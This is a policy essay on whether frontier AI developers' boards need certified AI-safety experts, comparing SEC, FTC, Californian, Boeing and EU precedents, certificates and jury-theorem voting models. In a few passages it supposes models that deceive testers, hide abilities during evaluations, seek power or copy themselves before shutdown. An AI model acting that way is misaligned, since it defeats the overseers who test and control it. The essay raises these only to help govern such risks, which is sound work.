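Many critics expected the rule to push companies into recruiting experts, even though a company without any could have left the subject out of its disclosures. They warned that there were too few candidates, especially for small companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that boards would become less diverse, because cybersecurity qualifications are expensive to obtain. One law firm thought companies might pay for an expert director with money they would otherwise spend on defending their systems. A few commenters worried that hackers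 or foreign governments would target the directors whom companies named as experts.

Some critics suggested that companies could instead disclose which outside experts advise the board, how often it meets the head of information security, or what training directors receive.

The SEC adopted the package in July 2023 without the item on directors. The vote was 3–2 along party lines (law firm Cooley, *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*). The SEC explained that it dropped the item because managers do most of the work of designing and running a company's defences, and directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee this work well, as they do with other complicated technical subjects. It added that the information might not matter to investors in every company, and that a company that considered an expert director essential would probably mention it anyway.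 Companies must still describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what expertise the responsible managers have.

The argument about investors does not apply well to AI. The SEC was writing a rule for thousands of companies, including many for which cybersecurity is a minor issue, whereas a rule for frontier AI developers would cover perhaps half a dozen companies whose main product is the source of the danger. The argument that generalists can oversee technical work is harder to dismiss, but the SEC cited only the comments, and no study, when accepting it. A board that decides whether to release a dangerous model is also more directly involved in technical judgements than a board that reviews its company's defences against hackers.

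The SEC does not appear to have revived the item. Senator Jack Reed has several times introduced a stricter bill, which would require a company with no cybersecurity expert on its board to explain what else it had done about the risk, but Congress has never passed it. In May 2025 banking groups asked the SEC to repeal another part of the 2023 package, the duty to report serious attacks within days. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, invited suggestions for cutting back the disclosure rules that would have included the item. The SEC therefore seems unlikely to require companies to disclose directors' expertise in AI safety any time soon.

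### Three requirements that followed failures

The requirements for Facebook, California's utilities and Boeing went beyond disclosure. Each one either required a company to have directors with a particular background or gave it a strong reason to do so.

| | Facebook, now Meta | California's electric utilities | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Federal Trade Commission order, announced in 2019 | State law, 2019 | Settlement with shareholders, approved in 2022 |
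| Background required | Every member of a privacy committee must understand compliance programmes and privacy policies, and have relevant experience | Every member of a board safety committee must have "relevant safety experience" | One new director, and at least three in total, with a background in aviation, engineering or product safety |
| Who judges it | Other directors | A state agency, each year | Boeing's board |
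| What happened later | The regulator alleged serious gaps in the privacy programme | PG&E equipment started a fire of nearly a million acres | A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight |

### Facebook's privacy committee

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Facebook in July 2019. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about their privacy and breaking a 2012 order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to set up a privacy committee made up entirely of independent directors.

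The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets two "baseline requirements" for members of the committee. The first is the ability to understand corporate compliance programmes and to read and understand privacy policies. The second is any other privacy and compliance experience reasonably necessary for the job. A director could probably meet this standard without knowing how Facebook's systems handled data, where many of the problems had been.

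A separate committee of independent directors, which nominates candidates for the board, decides whether each member meets the requirements. The FTC has no vote on this, but an FTC official must approve the outside assessor who reviews Facebook's privacy programme every two years, and the assessor may not rely mainly on what managers say. The FTC thus kept control over who assesses the company but let the company choose its directors, much as the *FRONTIER Act* would set standards for AI companies' auditors but not for their boards.

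The order protects committee members after they are appointed. Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a member for doing the committee's work in good faith. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Facebook's votes but less than two-thirds, so he cannot do this alone. Even a well-qualified director may hesitate to oppose a founder who can dismiss them, and a qualification rule alone would not fix that problem.

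Facebook named three members to the committee in May 2020, Business Insider reported. The chair was Nancy Killefer, a retired senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey who had been the US Treasury's chief financial officer. The others were Robert Kimmitt, a lawyer and former deputy Treasury secretary, and Peggy Alford, a sales executive at the payments company PayPal. Killefer and Kimmitt had joined the board only that March, so Facebook presumably recruited them partly for this committee. Both had worked on regulation or compliance, but none of the three had built a career in privacy. Facebook counted Alford as independent, although until 2019 she had been finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation run by Zuckerberg and his wife.

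Facebook's *Charter of the Privacy Committee* (2020) lets the committee hire its own privacy consultants at the company's expense, which could make up for some gaps in its members' knowledge. Members may also rely on information they receive unless they know it is wrong, and managers remain responsible for privacy.

In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, now called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order. It said the independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. FTC staff thought these presented "substantial risks to the public". The published accusation is so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot tell what most of the gaps and weaknesses were, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023). The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also wanted to stop the company from releasing new products until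 the assessor was satisfied with the programme, according to Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023).

Meta called the action a political stunt and challenged it in court. The FTC does not appear to have reached a final decision. A group of privacy organisations supported the FTC, arguing in EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* that the 2020 order seemed to have been ineffective.

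It would be unfair to blame the directors for all of this. The assessor's first review covered only the first 180 days of the new programme, when gaps were likely whoever sat on the committee. The committee may have known about the gaps and pressed managers to close them. But the public evidence indicates that the assessor, not the directors, found them, and the FTC had approved only the assessor.

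By 2024 the committee also oversaw Meta's compliance with rules on its products. In June 2025 Meta merged it with the audit committee. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) makes the new committee responsible for the accounts, privacy, cybersecurity, generative AI and the wellbeing of young users. Every member must still meet the FTC's baseline requirements, as well as Nasdaq's rules on financial literacy, but the charter doesn't require any member to understand AI.

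The merger seems to favour people from finance, since candidates must now also qualify for an audit committee. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists three members from May 2026. Killefer is still the chair. Alford, now finance chief of the online marketplace eBay, has rejoined the committee and also chairs the nominating committee that found its members qualified. The third member is John Arnold, an investor who made his career in energy trading. In *Privacy Progress*, on its website, Meta praises the members' experience in "similar oversight roles". That description is accurate, but such experience isn't expertise in privacy.

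The FTC's order will last for at least 20 years, so a committee designed in 2019 to protect personal data could be overseeing Meta's AI products in 2040. A rule on AI expertise might become outdated even faster. The SEC declined to define "cybersecurity" in its 2023 rules because a definition could soon be out of date.

### California's wildfire law

California instead offered utilities a reward for putting people with safety experience on their boards. The state's largest utility, PG&E, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment started a series of fires. One of them, the Camp Fire, killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The legislature passed AB 1054 that July, creating a fund of about $21 billion to help utilities pay claims from future fires.

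Under AB 1054, a utility can apply each year for a safety certificate. To qualify, it must have, among other things, an approved plan for preventing fires, executive pay that depends partly on safety, and a board safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience".

Utilities do not have to apply for the certificate, but large ones have strong reasons to. If a certified utility's equipment starts a fire, regulators presume that the utility acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt about its conduct. If regulators later decide that the utility was at fault, the certificate limits how much it has to pay back to the fund, which could save PG&E billions of dollars.

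AB 1054 does not define relevant safety experience. The utility describes its directors' backgrounds, and state officials decide whether that experience is sufficient. The state's public utilities commission made this decision until the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety took over in 2021. The officials review documents about the whole company, so their review is much less searching than an ECB interview with a bank chair. Unlike the FTC, however, they must be satisfied with the directors, and they repeat the review every year.

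In 2017, consultants working for the state recommended that PG&E put more safety expertise on its board. When the company prepared to replace most of its directors in early 2019, Governor Gavin Newsom complained that the candidates included too many hedge fund financiers and too few people who knew about safety. The board that took over when PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020 had more safety expertise. Cheryl Campbell, who had run the gas business of another utility, chaired its safety committee. The board also included Craig Fugate, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and Michael Niggli, a former president of San Diego Gas & Electric, which many in the industry regarded as the best utility at preventing wildfires.

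AB 1054 was probably only part of the reason for these appointments. PG&E needed the state's approval to leave bankruptcy, and Newsom had made clear what kind of board he wanted. A financially healthy company seeking the same certificate might have relabelled its existing directors as experts.

PG&E received a certificate in January 2021. In April the public utilities commission placed the company under closer supervision because it had not focused its tree-cutting on the most dangerous power lines. In July a tree fell against a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. Southern California Edison received a certificate in December 2024, less than a month before the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles. The company has said its equipment may have started that fire.

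These fires show that a certificate is a poor guide to whether a utility is safe. They are much weaker evidence about the directors, who had been at PG&E for only a year before the Dixie Fire and had inherited tens of thousands of miles of old power lines. PG&E's record appears to have improved since then, and the company attributes much of this to settings that cut the power within a tenth of a second when something touches a line. Nobody seems to have tested whether the new directors influenced the decision to use these settings.

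A state could offer AI developers a similar bargain, such as some protection from lawsuits in return for a board committee with relevant experience. This would avoid forcing experts on unwilling companies. But the protection would also weaken a company's financial reason to be careful, and if officials accepted loose qualifications, the public would give up some of its right to compensation for very little in return.

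### Boeing's new director

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that a new flight-control system had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down because of a faulty sensor reading. Shareholders, led by pension funds from New York and Colorado, sued Boeing's directors in a Delaware court for failing to oversee safety.

In September 2021 the judge allowed the main claim to proceed. The shareholders had alleged that before the crashes Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly and relied on managers to decide what to tell it. The parties then settled. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to change how it was run. The court approved the settlement in February 2022.

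One of these changes was to appoint another independent director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight, and to keep at least three such directors on the board. Expertise in any one of these areas was enough, so an executive who had sold aircraft parts for thirty years could have qualified without having worked on safety, although people often describe this as a seat for an aviation safety expert.

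David Gitlin, who joined Boeing's board in June 2022, seems to have been the director the settlement required. He ran Carrier, an air conditioner maker, and had previously led a large aerospace supplier. He knew the aerospace industry well, but he had trained as a lawyer and was not a safety specialist. Boeing's board both chose him and judged his qualifications. The shareholders could have gone back to court if Boeing had appointed nobody suitable, but the criteria were so broad that they would have struggled to show that a candidate didn't meet them.

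Before the settlement, Boeing had already been adding directors with more direct experience of safety, and in 2019 it created a board committee on aerospace safety. By 2022 its directors included John Richardson, an admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme; Stayce Harris, a retired general and airline pilot; and David Joyce, a former head of General Electric's aircraft engine business.

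In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. None of the 177 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, and blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision in its factory. The following month, experts appointed by the Federal Aviation Administration reported a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce.

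Boeing's experience is still evidence against the view that the right directors will fix an unsafe company, although directors cannot check bolts and the board's experts may have prevented other accidents. The board also had aviation experience before the crashes. Lawrence Kellner, a director since 2011, was a former chief executive of Continental Airlines and would surely have qualified under the settlement. The shareholders complained that nobody on the board had made safety a regular subject, and knowing about aircraft had not been enough to make the directors ask about it.

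OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies, so their shareholders could bring a similar case after a disaster and demand a safety expert on the board as part of a settlement. The expert would join too late to affect the decision that caused the harm. The terms would depend on what the shareholders' lawyers could negotiate, and people harmed outside the company would have no say in them.

### Training every director

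Two EU laws require directors to learn about cybersecurity, but neither reserves a board seat for an expert. The NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. Members of each organisation's top management body, usually its board, must take training that gives them enough knowledge to identify risks and assess how the organisation manages them. They must also approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, and they can be held liable if it breaks the rules on those measures.

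The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, is more demanding. Directors must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training that matches the technology risks their company faces. A bank that runs most of its business on complicated software should therefore train its board more thoroughly than a small investment firm.

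Training avoids some of the objections that led the SEC to drop its item. Companies can keep their existing directors and do not have to compete for a small number of experts, which would be a serious problem in AI. The board also does not end up leaving the subject to one director. Some of the SEC's critics had suggested that companies disclose training instead of naming experts.

Directors can easily satisfy a training requirement without learning much. Neither NIS2 nor DORA sets an exam or a minimum number of hours. Germany's version of NIS2 requires regular training, but once every three years is enough, according to the government's explanatory notes. A supervisor can easily check whether a director attended a course, but not whether they understood it. NIS2's largest fines are for failing to protect systems or report attacks, not for skipping training. Financial supervisors are better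 placed to enforce DORA because they can ask about technology when they assess a bank director's fitness.

There is little evidence yet on whether either law has improved directors' oversight. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 of them for delays. Researchers will also find it hard to separate the effect of training from the effect of the technical requirements that came with it.

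NIS2 does not list developing AI models among its sectors. Some of Alphabet's and Meta's European subsidiaries probably fall under it because they provide cloud services or social networks, but the duty would apply to those subsidiaries' managers, not to the parent companies' boards in California. The duty also concerns cybersecurity, which overlaps with AI safety on questions such as protecting a model from theft but not on whether the model itself is dangerous.

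An equivalent duty for AI would be fairly easy to add at OpenAI, because the California memorandum already requires yearly legal training for directors who sit on both boards. A course on AI safety would need different teachers, preferably from outside the company, because managers who picked the course could control which of their own decisions directors learn to question.

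## What would count as AI safety competence, and can it be certified?

AI safety competence has no agreed definition. A director of a frontier AI developer could use at least four kinds of knowledge: machine learning, how to test models for dangerous abilities and hidden aims, security, and how to manage risk in a hazardous industry. Few people have all four. Several organisations sell certificates in AI governance or AI security, but those that require an exam barely cover catastrophic risks, and the courses that do cover those risks don't seem to have an exam. A law on expert directors would therefore probably have to define an expert by experience, as the SEC did for financial experts, and small changes in wording would change who qualifies.

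### Four kinds of competence

Suppose managers ask the board to let a new model carry out AI research inside the company. Their safety report makes four claims:

- The model is only slightly more capable than the last one, so most of the old test results still apply.
- It used to deceive its testers, but further training has fixed that.
- Nobody outside the company can steal it.
- The remaining risk is low, and staff will switch the model off if anything goes wrong.

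A director who knew machine learning could question whether the model had really changed so little. New abilities sometimes appear without warning, so she would ask how much more computing power went into this model and whether the training method was new. Companies differ on how much growth calls for fresh tests. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework set the threshold at a doubling of "effective compute", Anthropic's at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold one. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.)

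Assessing the claim about deception requires someone who has worked on evaluations or on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to correct bad behaviour can reinforce it, so the director would ask whether the model had stopped deceiving people or had only learned to hide its deception better. Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

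A security specialist would ask whom the company expects to keep out. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the think tank RAND, which found that there may be no company that can, without government help, stop a determined state from stealing a model. The specialist would also ask how many employees can copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When OpenAI (2024) appointed Paul Nakasone to its board, it said it had to protect those weights, its training supercomputers and its customers' data.

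Someone who had run a chemical plant would not need to know much about AI to question the claim that the risk is low. They could ask what result would have made the managers call it high, who can stop the model without asking the chief executive, and whether those people have practised doing so. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that halts it, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that AI projects adopt the same principle. She also wants a wide margin between the test results that staff must report and those that force a halt.

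Experience of evaluations and alignment is probably the hardest of the four for a board to do without. A sensible lay director might think to ask several of the questions about theft and shutdown, but she would be much less likely to guess that training can hide a fault instead of removing it.

### Why a standard test is difficult

Examiners need to agree on the right answers, but AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he calls these figures subjective beliefs and doesn't claim they are precise. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about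 the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not", after a team at University College London approached more than 4,000 researchers. The three sources cover different questions, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but an examiner could not mark a candidate's estimate of the risk as right or wrong.

This doesn't rule out an exam, because a candidate who thinks the danger is tiny can still explain how a model might underperform on purpose during a test. Keeping the questions up to date may be a bigger problem, because developers replace their models so often. Christiano reports that OpenAI predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If that happened, the methods covered by a two-year certificate could be obsolete before it expired.

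A rule could accept published research in machine learning instead of an exam. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many machine learning researchers know little about catastrophic risk. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who replied (about 10%), about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their own familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety.

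| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| *AI safety* | |
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: the idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
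| *Machine learning* | |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

These results are easy to overstate. Of the experts Field surveyed, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but the abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, although Hastings-Woodhouse cites the survey as evidence that familiarity strongly predicts how people see the risk. The correlation also doesn't show whether learning about safety makes people worry or worried people read about safety. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

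The survey has other limits. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. No more than about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme in which Field ran the survey. Respondents rated their own familiarity, and someone can know a term without being able to judge a safety report. Coherent extrapolated volition, for instance, is an idea from 2004 that has little to do with how companies test models today. Familiarity has probably also grown since Field published the results in February 2025.

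Even so, the survey supports Hastings-Woodhouse's warning against treating a publication record as proof that someone can assess these risks. It also gives some reason for any definition of competence to separate safety knowledge from machine learning knowledge, since the safety researchers were slightly less familiar with the machine learning concepts than their colleagues.

### What existing certificates test

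Most certificates in AI governance and security are for people at companies that use AI or build it into ordinary products, a much larger market than the few companies that train frontier models. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, outlines an exam on AI law, impact assessments and the monitoring of AI systems. In one sample question, candidates choose whether an explainable system is one that people can understand, disclose, design or document. A director might answer correctly without knowing how to question a test for deception by a model.

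In *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*, ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security professionals, lists 22 tasks for security managers, such as checking AI products from outside suppliers. Its *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) FAQs* says candidates must already hold one of two established security qualifications. The exam lasts two and a half hours, according to *Advanced in AI Security Management* by Digicomp, a training company. The AAISM is probably the best evidence of competence among the certificates, but it shows that someone can protect a company that uses AI, and protecting a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service requires more than that.

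The Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) and Northeastern University award a certificate called "Trusted AI Safety Expert". According to Theimer (2025) in *Introducing TAISE*, candidates take the exam online, unsupervised and with open notes. They need 80% to pass, and the $795 fee includes a second attempt. The certificate has no prerequisites, and its ten modules cover subjects such as cloud security and data privacy (Cloud Security Alliance, *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*). Only one module, an introduction, has AI safety in its title.

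This may be a good course for someone who manages AI tools at a hospital or a bank. But if a state required a committee of "AI safety experts" without defining the term, as Fan and Nguyen propose, a company could appoint a friendly director, pay the $795 and cite the certificate as proof of expertise.

The courses for directors are also about using AI. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and Carnegie Mellon University offer the most substantial one, the *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program*, which costs $3,995 to $4,995. Most of its modules concern data, strategy and infrastructure. The University of New South Wales runs a two-day course that covers business cases, legal compliance and AI's effect on a company's workforce, according to the listings site Studynext. NACD also offers *AI Strategy and Governance*, a two-hour workshop that earns a certificate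 for the whole board.

Advice written for companies that use AI can mislead the directors of a company that trains it. *How AI Will Impact Cybersecurity Regulatory and Disclosure Matters* (Badanes, Brennan and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of an NACD handbook, sets out seven steps for governing high-risk AI. The last is a "kill switch" for a system that staff cannot bring back within approved limits. This is sensible for a bank with a faulty lending model, but a frontier developer's board also has to ask whether a model might copy itself elsewhere before staff can shut it down.

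Some courses cover frontier risks. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* teaches alignment, evaluations and scalable oversight in groups of about eight, each led by someone who works in the field. Its *Frontier AI Governance* course covers policy and expressly excludes corporate compliance. Both are free. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs an eight-week reading course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), on subjects such as misalignment, with no work between meetings. None of the three advertises an exam. BlueDot gives a digital certificate to people who complete its introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, but the certificate mainly shows participation.

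| Course or certificate | Study time | Exam | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, AI governance | At least 30 hours advised | 100 multiple-choice questions in 3 hours | Not in the outline |
| ISACA, AI security management | Not stated | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | Not in the outline |
| Cloud Security Alliance, "Trusted AI Safety Expert" | 10 modules | 60 multiple-choice questions in 2 hours, unsupervised | One introductory module at most |
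| NACD and Carnegie Mellon, for directors | 22 hours | Yes, with two attempts | None named |
| University of New South Wales, for directors | 18 hours | None mentioned | None named |
| BlueDot Impact, technical safety | 30 hours | None mentioned | Main subject |
| BlueDot Impact, frontier governance | About 40 hours | None mentioned | Main subject |

BlueDot's technical course takes as little as six days, so in about a week, directors who already understand machine learning could fill many of the gaps that Field found. They would learn what to ask, but learning to judge the answers takes longer, and a multiple-choice exam would test that skill poorly.

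A better exam would resemble the simulator test for nuclear operators. Examiners could give candidates a realistic safety report with several planted flaws, such as an evaluation that the model could easily recognise as a test, and see how many they find. Candidates could do well whatever they thought about the probability of a catastrophe, and examiners could write a new report each year. The exam would miss any flaw that the examiners didn't know about, which is a real limitation in such a young field. Only a few companies would need it, so an interview based on the same report would probably be cheaper than a formal certificate.

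### Three definitions and four directors

Without a usable certificate, a rule would have to rely on experience. The three illustrative definitions below follow the SEC's pattern for financial experts, which lists required attributes and acceptable ways to have acquired them.

| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How developers train AI models | Understanding | Understanding | General understanding |
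| Tests for dangerous capabilities and misalignment | Experience designing or running them on frontier models | Ability to assess them | General understanding |
| Safety reports | Experience writing or reviewing them for AI models | Experience writing, reviewing or actively supervising them, for AI or another dangerous technology | Experience overseeing risk in any complex business |
| Security and other safeguards | Understanding | Understanding | General understanding |
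| The board's role in safety | Understanding | Understanding | Understanding |
| How the person learned all this | Technical work on AI safety | Technical or senior work in AI, security or a hazardous industry | Any of those, supervising people who do them, or "other relevant experience" |

Four of the OpenAI Foundation's directors show how much the wording matters.

| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
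| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Zico Kolter, machine-learning professor | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| Paul Nakasone, former cyber commander | Fails | Arguable | Passes |
| David Vélez, technology chief executive | Fails | Fails | Probably passes |

Christiano easily meets even the narrow definition. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has also evaluated frontier models for the US government, as the OpenAI Foundation mentioned when it appointed him.

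Kolter is a closer case. When he joined the board in 2024, OpenAI cited his work on automated ways to evaluate how robust AI models are. His website also lists research on the security of language models and his role as co-founder of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. Testing whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards is not quite the same as testing whether the model has dangerous aims of its own, so a strict examiner might hesitate to pass him. A typical machine-learning professor, with no research on safety, would clearly fail.

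Nakasone led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. He may well know more than anyone else on the board about how a foreign state would steal a model, but his career did not involve testing AI models, so he fails the narrow definition. He meets the middle definition only if he can assess such tests. He joined the SSC in June 2024 and has presumably seen many safety reports since. But if time on the committee counted as experience, a company could appoint an unqualified director and wait for them to qualify, so a careful drafter would exclude it.

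Vélez worked in investment banking and venture capital before founding Nubank in 2013, according to 康 (2026) in *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理*. The bank now has more than 135 million customers. Running a large regulated business that depends on software would probably satisfy the wide definition, though it doesn't make him an AI safety expert in any ordinary sense. Most technology chief executives would probably meet the wide definition too, which makes it nearly useless for screening directors.

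The narrow definition has the opposite fault. It would exclude an engineer who had spent thirty years keeping nuclear submarines safe, but allow a committee of three alignment researchers who had never dealt with espionage or an industrial accident. The middle definition might include both the engineer and Nakasone, depending on how one reads "ability to assess", a vague phrase that a company judging its own directors could interpret very broadly.

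Requiring all four kinds of experience would not solve this, because none of the four men appears to have them all. If a rule reserved only one seat, the narrow definition would probably be the best choice, because it is the hardest of the three to interpret loosely and secures the knowledge a board is least likely to have already.

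## Must every director be qualified, or only the board as a whole?

EU bank rules test both the individual directors and the board as a whole. Every director needs a basic grasp of the whole business, and the board together needs deeper knowledge of each part of it. A similar rule for AI developers would require all directors to know something about AI safety, but only a few to be experts. It should probably require more than one expert. In a simple voting model, a lone expert adds fairly little unless the other directors follow her, and if they do, the board repeats her mistakes.

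### The two tests in banking

Under the individual test, the ECB assesses each candidate on criteria such as experience and reputation. Under ESMA's *Draft Joint Guidelines on the Assessment of the Suitability of Members* (2026), directors would be expected to understand even the areas their colleagues are responsible for. The ECB also looks for specialised experience in anyone who will chair the audit or risk committee.

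The ECB assesses the board as a whole for "collective suitability" and lists 13 areas of knowledge it should cover, including accounting, risk management and IT security. It expects enough directors to know each area for the board to discuss it properly and challenge proposals. That seems to rule out relying on one specialist per subject, although the ECB doesn't say how many directors are enough. The National Bank of Belgium's *Collective suitability* is more specific about IT and security, and recommends that at least one executive and one non-executive director have experience in these areas.

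The draft guidelines would generally apply the collective test separately to the executives and to the directors who oversee them. At Anthropic, the only two directors who have worked on AI safety are the chief executive and the president, so the outside directors would have to pass without them. The European Banking Federation complains that the draft seems to assume a company with separate boards for management and supervision. Anthropic has only one board, but the reason for separating the groups still applies, since an executive's expertise doesn't help anyone else challenge that executive.

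Banks and regulators also disagree about which subjects belong in the test for individual directors and which in the test for the whole board. The Federation wants to require knowledge of climate risk only from the board as a whole. An AI rule would raise the same question, but there is a strong case for testing each director's basic safety knowledge, because a dangerous model is the main risk in the business.

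A bank must reassess its board when a director leaves or when its business changes materially. If the board falls short, ESMA would let the supervisor order training, move duties between directors or require new members. In the worst case the bank could lose its licence.

### Filling in a suitability matrix

Many banks check collective suitability with a matrix, a table of each director's score in each area of knowledge. They use it to compare what the board knows with what it needs to know (Better Regulation, *Assessment of the collective suitability of the management body*). The EU agencies supply a template, but banks may use their own method.

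The matrix below is for an imagined AI developer with a chief executive and five non-executive directors. A score of 0 means no knowledge, 1 basic, 2 good and 3 expert. Suppose the rule requires every director to score at least 1 in every area, and at least two non-executives to score 2 or more.

| Area | Chief executive | Chair, from software | Banker | Retired general | Safety researcher | Drug company executive | Non-executives with 2 or more |
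|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How developers train AI models | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and hidden aims | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | **1** |
| Security | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Managing risk in a hazardous industry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Finance and accounts | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The board fails the collective test on model testing, because the safety researcher is the only non-executive who knows much about it. Two directors also fail the individual test. The banker needs a course on AI, and the safety researcher needs one on accounts. The board would still satisfy a rule that only reserved a seat for an expert, despite all three problems.

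Adding up the scores would hide the gap. The testing and hazardous-industries rows both total 9, but 3 of the testing points come from the chief executive, whom the other directors are supposed to oversee.

The result also depends on who scores the directors. If the chair gave himself a 2 for testing, the gap would disappear. In its *Governing body skills matrix*, Australia's Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission suggests that either members score themselves and the chair moderates the scores, or an independent third party scores them. The third party is the better choice for an AI developer, because few chairs could tell good knowledge of AI testing from basic knowledge.

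### One expert among nine directors

Suppose nine directors vote on whether a model is safe enough to release, and one answer is correct. Each director is right 55% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss, and one director's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right about 62% of the time, because it can be right even when some directors are wrong. Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that the probability of the majority being right approaches 100% as such a group grows.

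If an expert who is right 90% of the time replaces one director, the board's accuracy rises only to about 71%. Her vote decides the outcome only when the other eight directors split evenly, which happens about a quarter of the time.

If the other eight all defer to her, the board is right 90% of the time. On these assumptions they should defer, because under the mathematical rule for weighting votes by competence, the expert's vote would outweigh the other eight combined. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that such weights can help large groups even if they track competence imperfectly.

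But the other directors have to know how often she is right. If she is right only 60% of the time, deferring to her is slightly worse than letting nine generalists vote.

Her mistakes may also follow a pattern. Suppose one decision in ten concerns a model that hides its abilities during tests, and she gets all of those decisions wrong because she trusts the tests too much. She can still be right 90% of the time overall. A board that defers to her will approve all of those models, whereas eight generalists voting independently would outvote her about 48% of the time.

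### When directors make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic assumption here. Directors read the same board papers, which managers mostly write, and talk to each other. Researchers often model this dependence with an "opinion leader", whom each voter follows with a fixed probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is the square of that probability. Directors who each follow the managers' recommendation half the time would therefore cast votes with a correlation of 0.25.

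If management's recommendation is also right 55% of the time, the majority of nine generalists is right only 56% of the time, hardly better than one director. Managers usually know their own models well enough to be right more than 55% of the time, but they also have a commercial reason to prefer one answer.

| Experts among nine directors | Everyone votes independently | Generalists follow managers half the time | Everyone defers to the experts |
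|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 56% | Not applicable |
| One | 71% | 60% | 90% |
| Three | 87% | 74% | 97% |

One expert adds about nine percentage points to the independent board, but only about four to the board that relies on its managers. Three experts do much better in every column.

The figures in the table hold only if the experts make independent mistakes, which is doubtful in a small field where many people have worked at the same few companies. If each of the three follows the prevailing view among researchers half the time, and that view is right 90% of the time, deferring to their majority gives the right answer 94% of the time instead of 97%. That halves the gain over having one expert. Choosing experts who learned the subject in different places would help.

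Adding more generalists would not solve the problem. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews earlier work finding that even one very influential source can limit a group's accuracy, however large the group. Under Karge's formula, a very large group of people who are each right 55% of the time is sure to reach a correct majority only if each person follows the leader less than about 9% of the time. Above that rate, when the leader is wrong, most of the group will tend to be wrong too.

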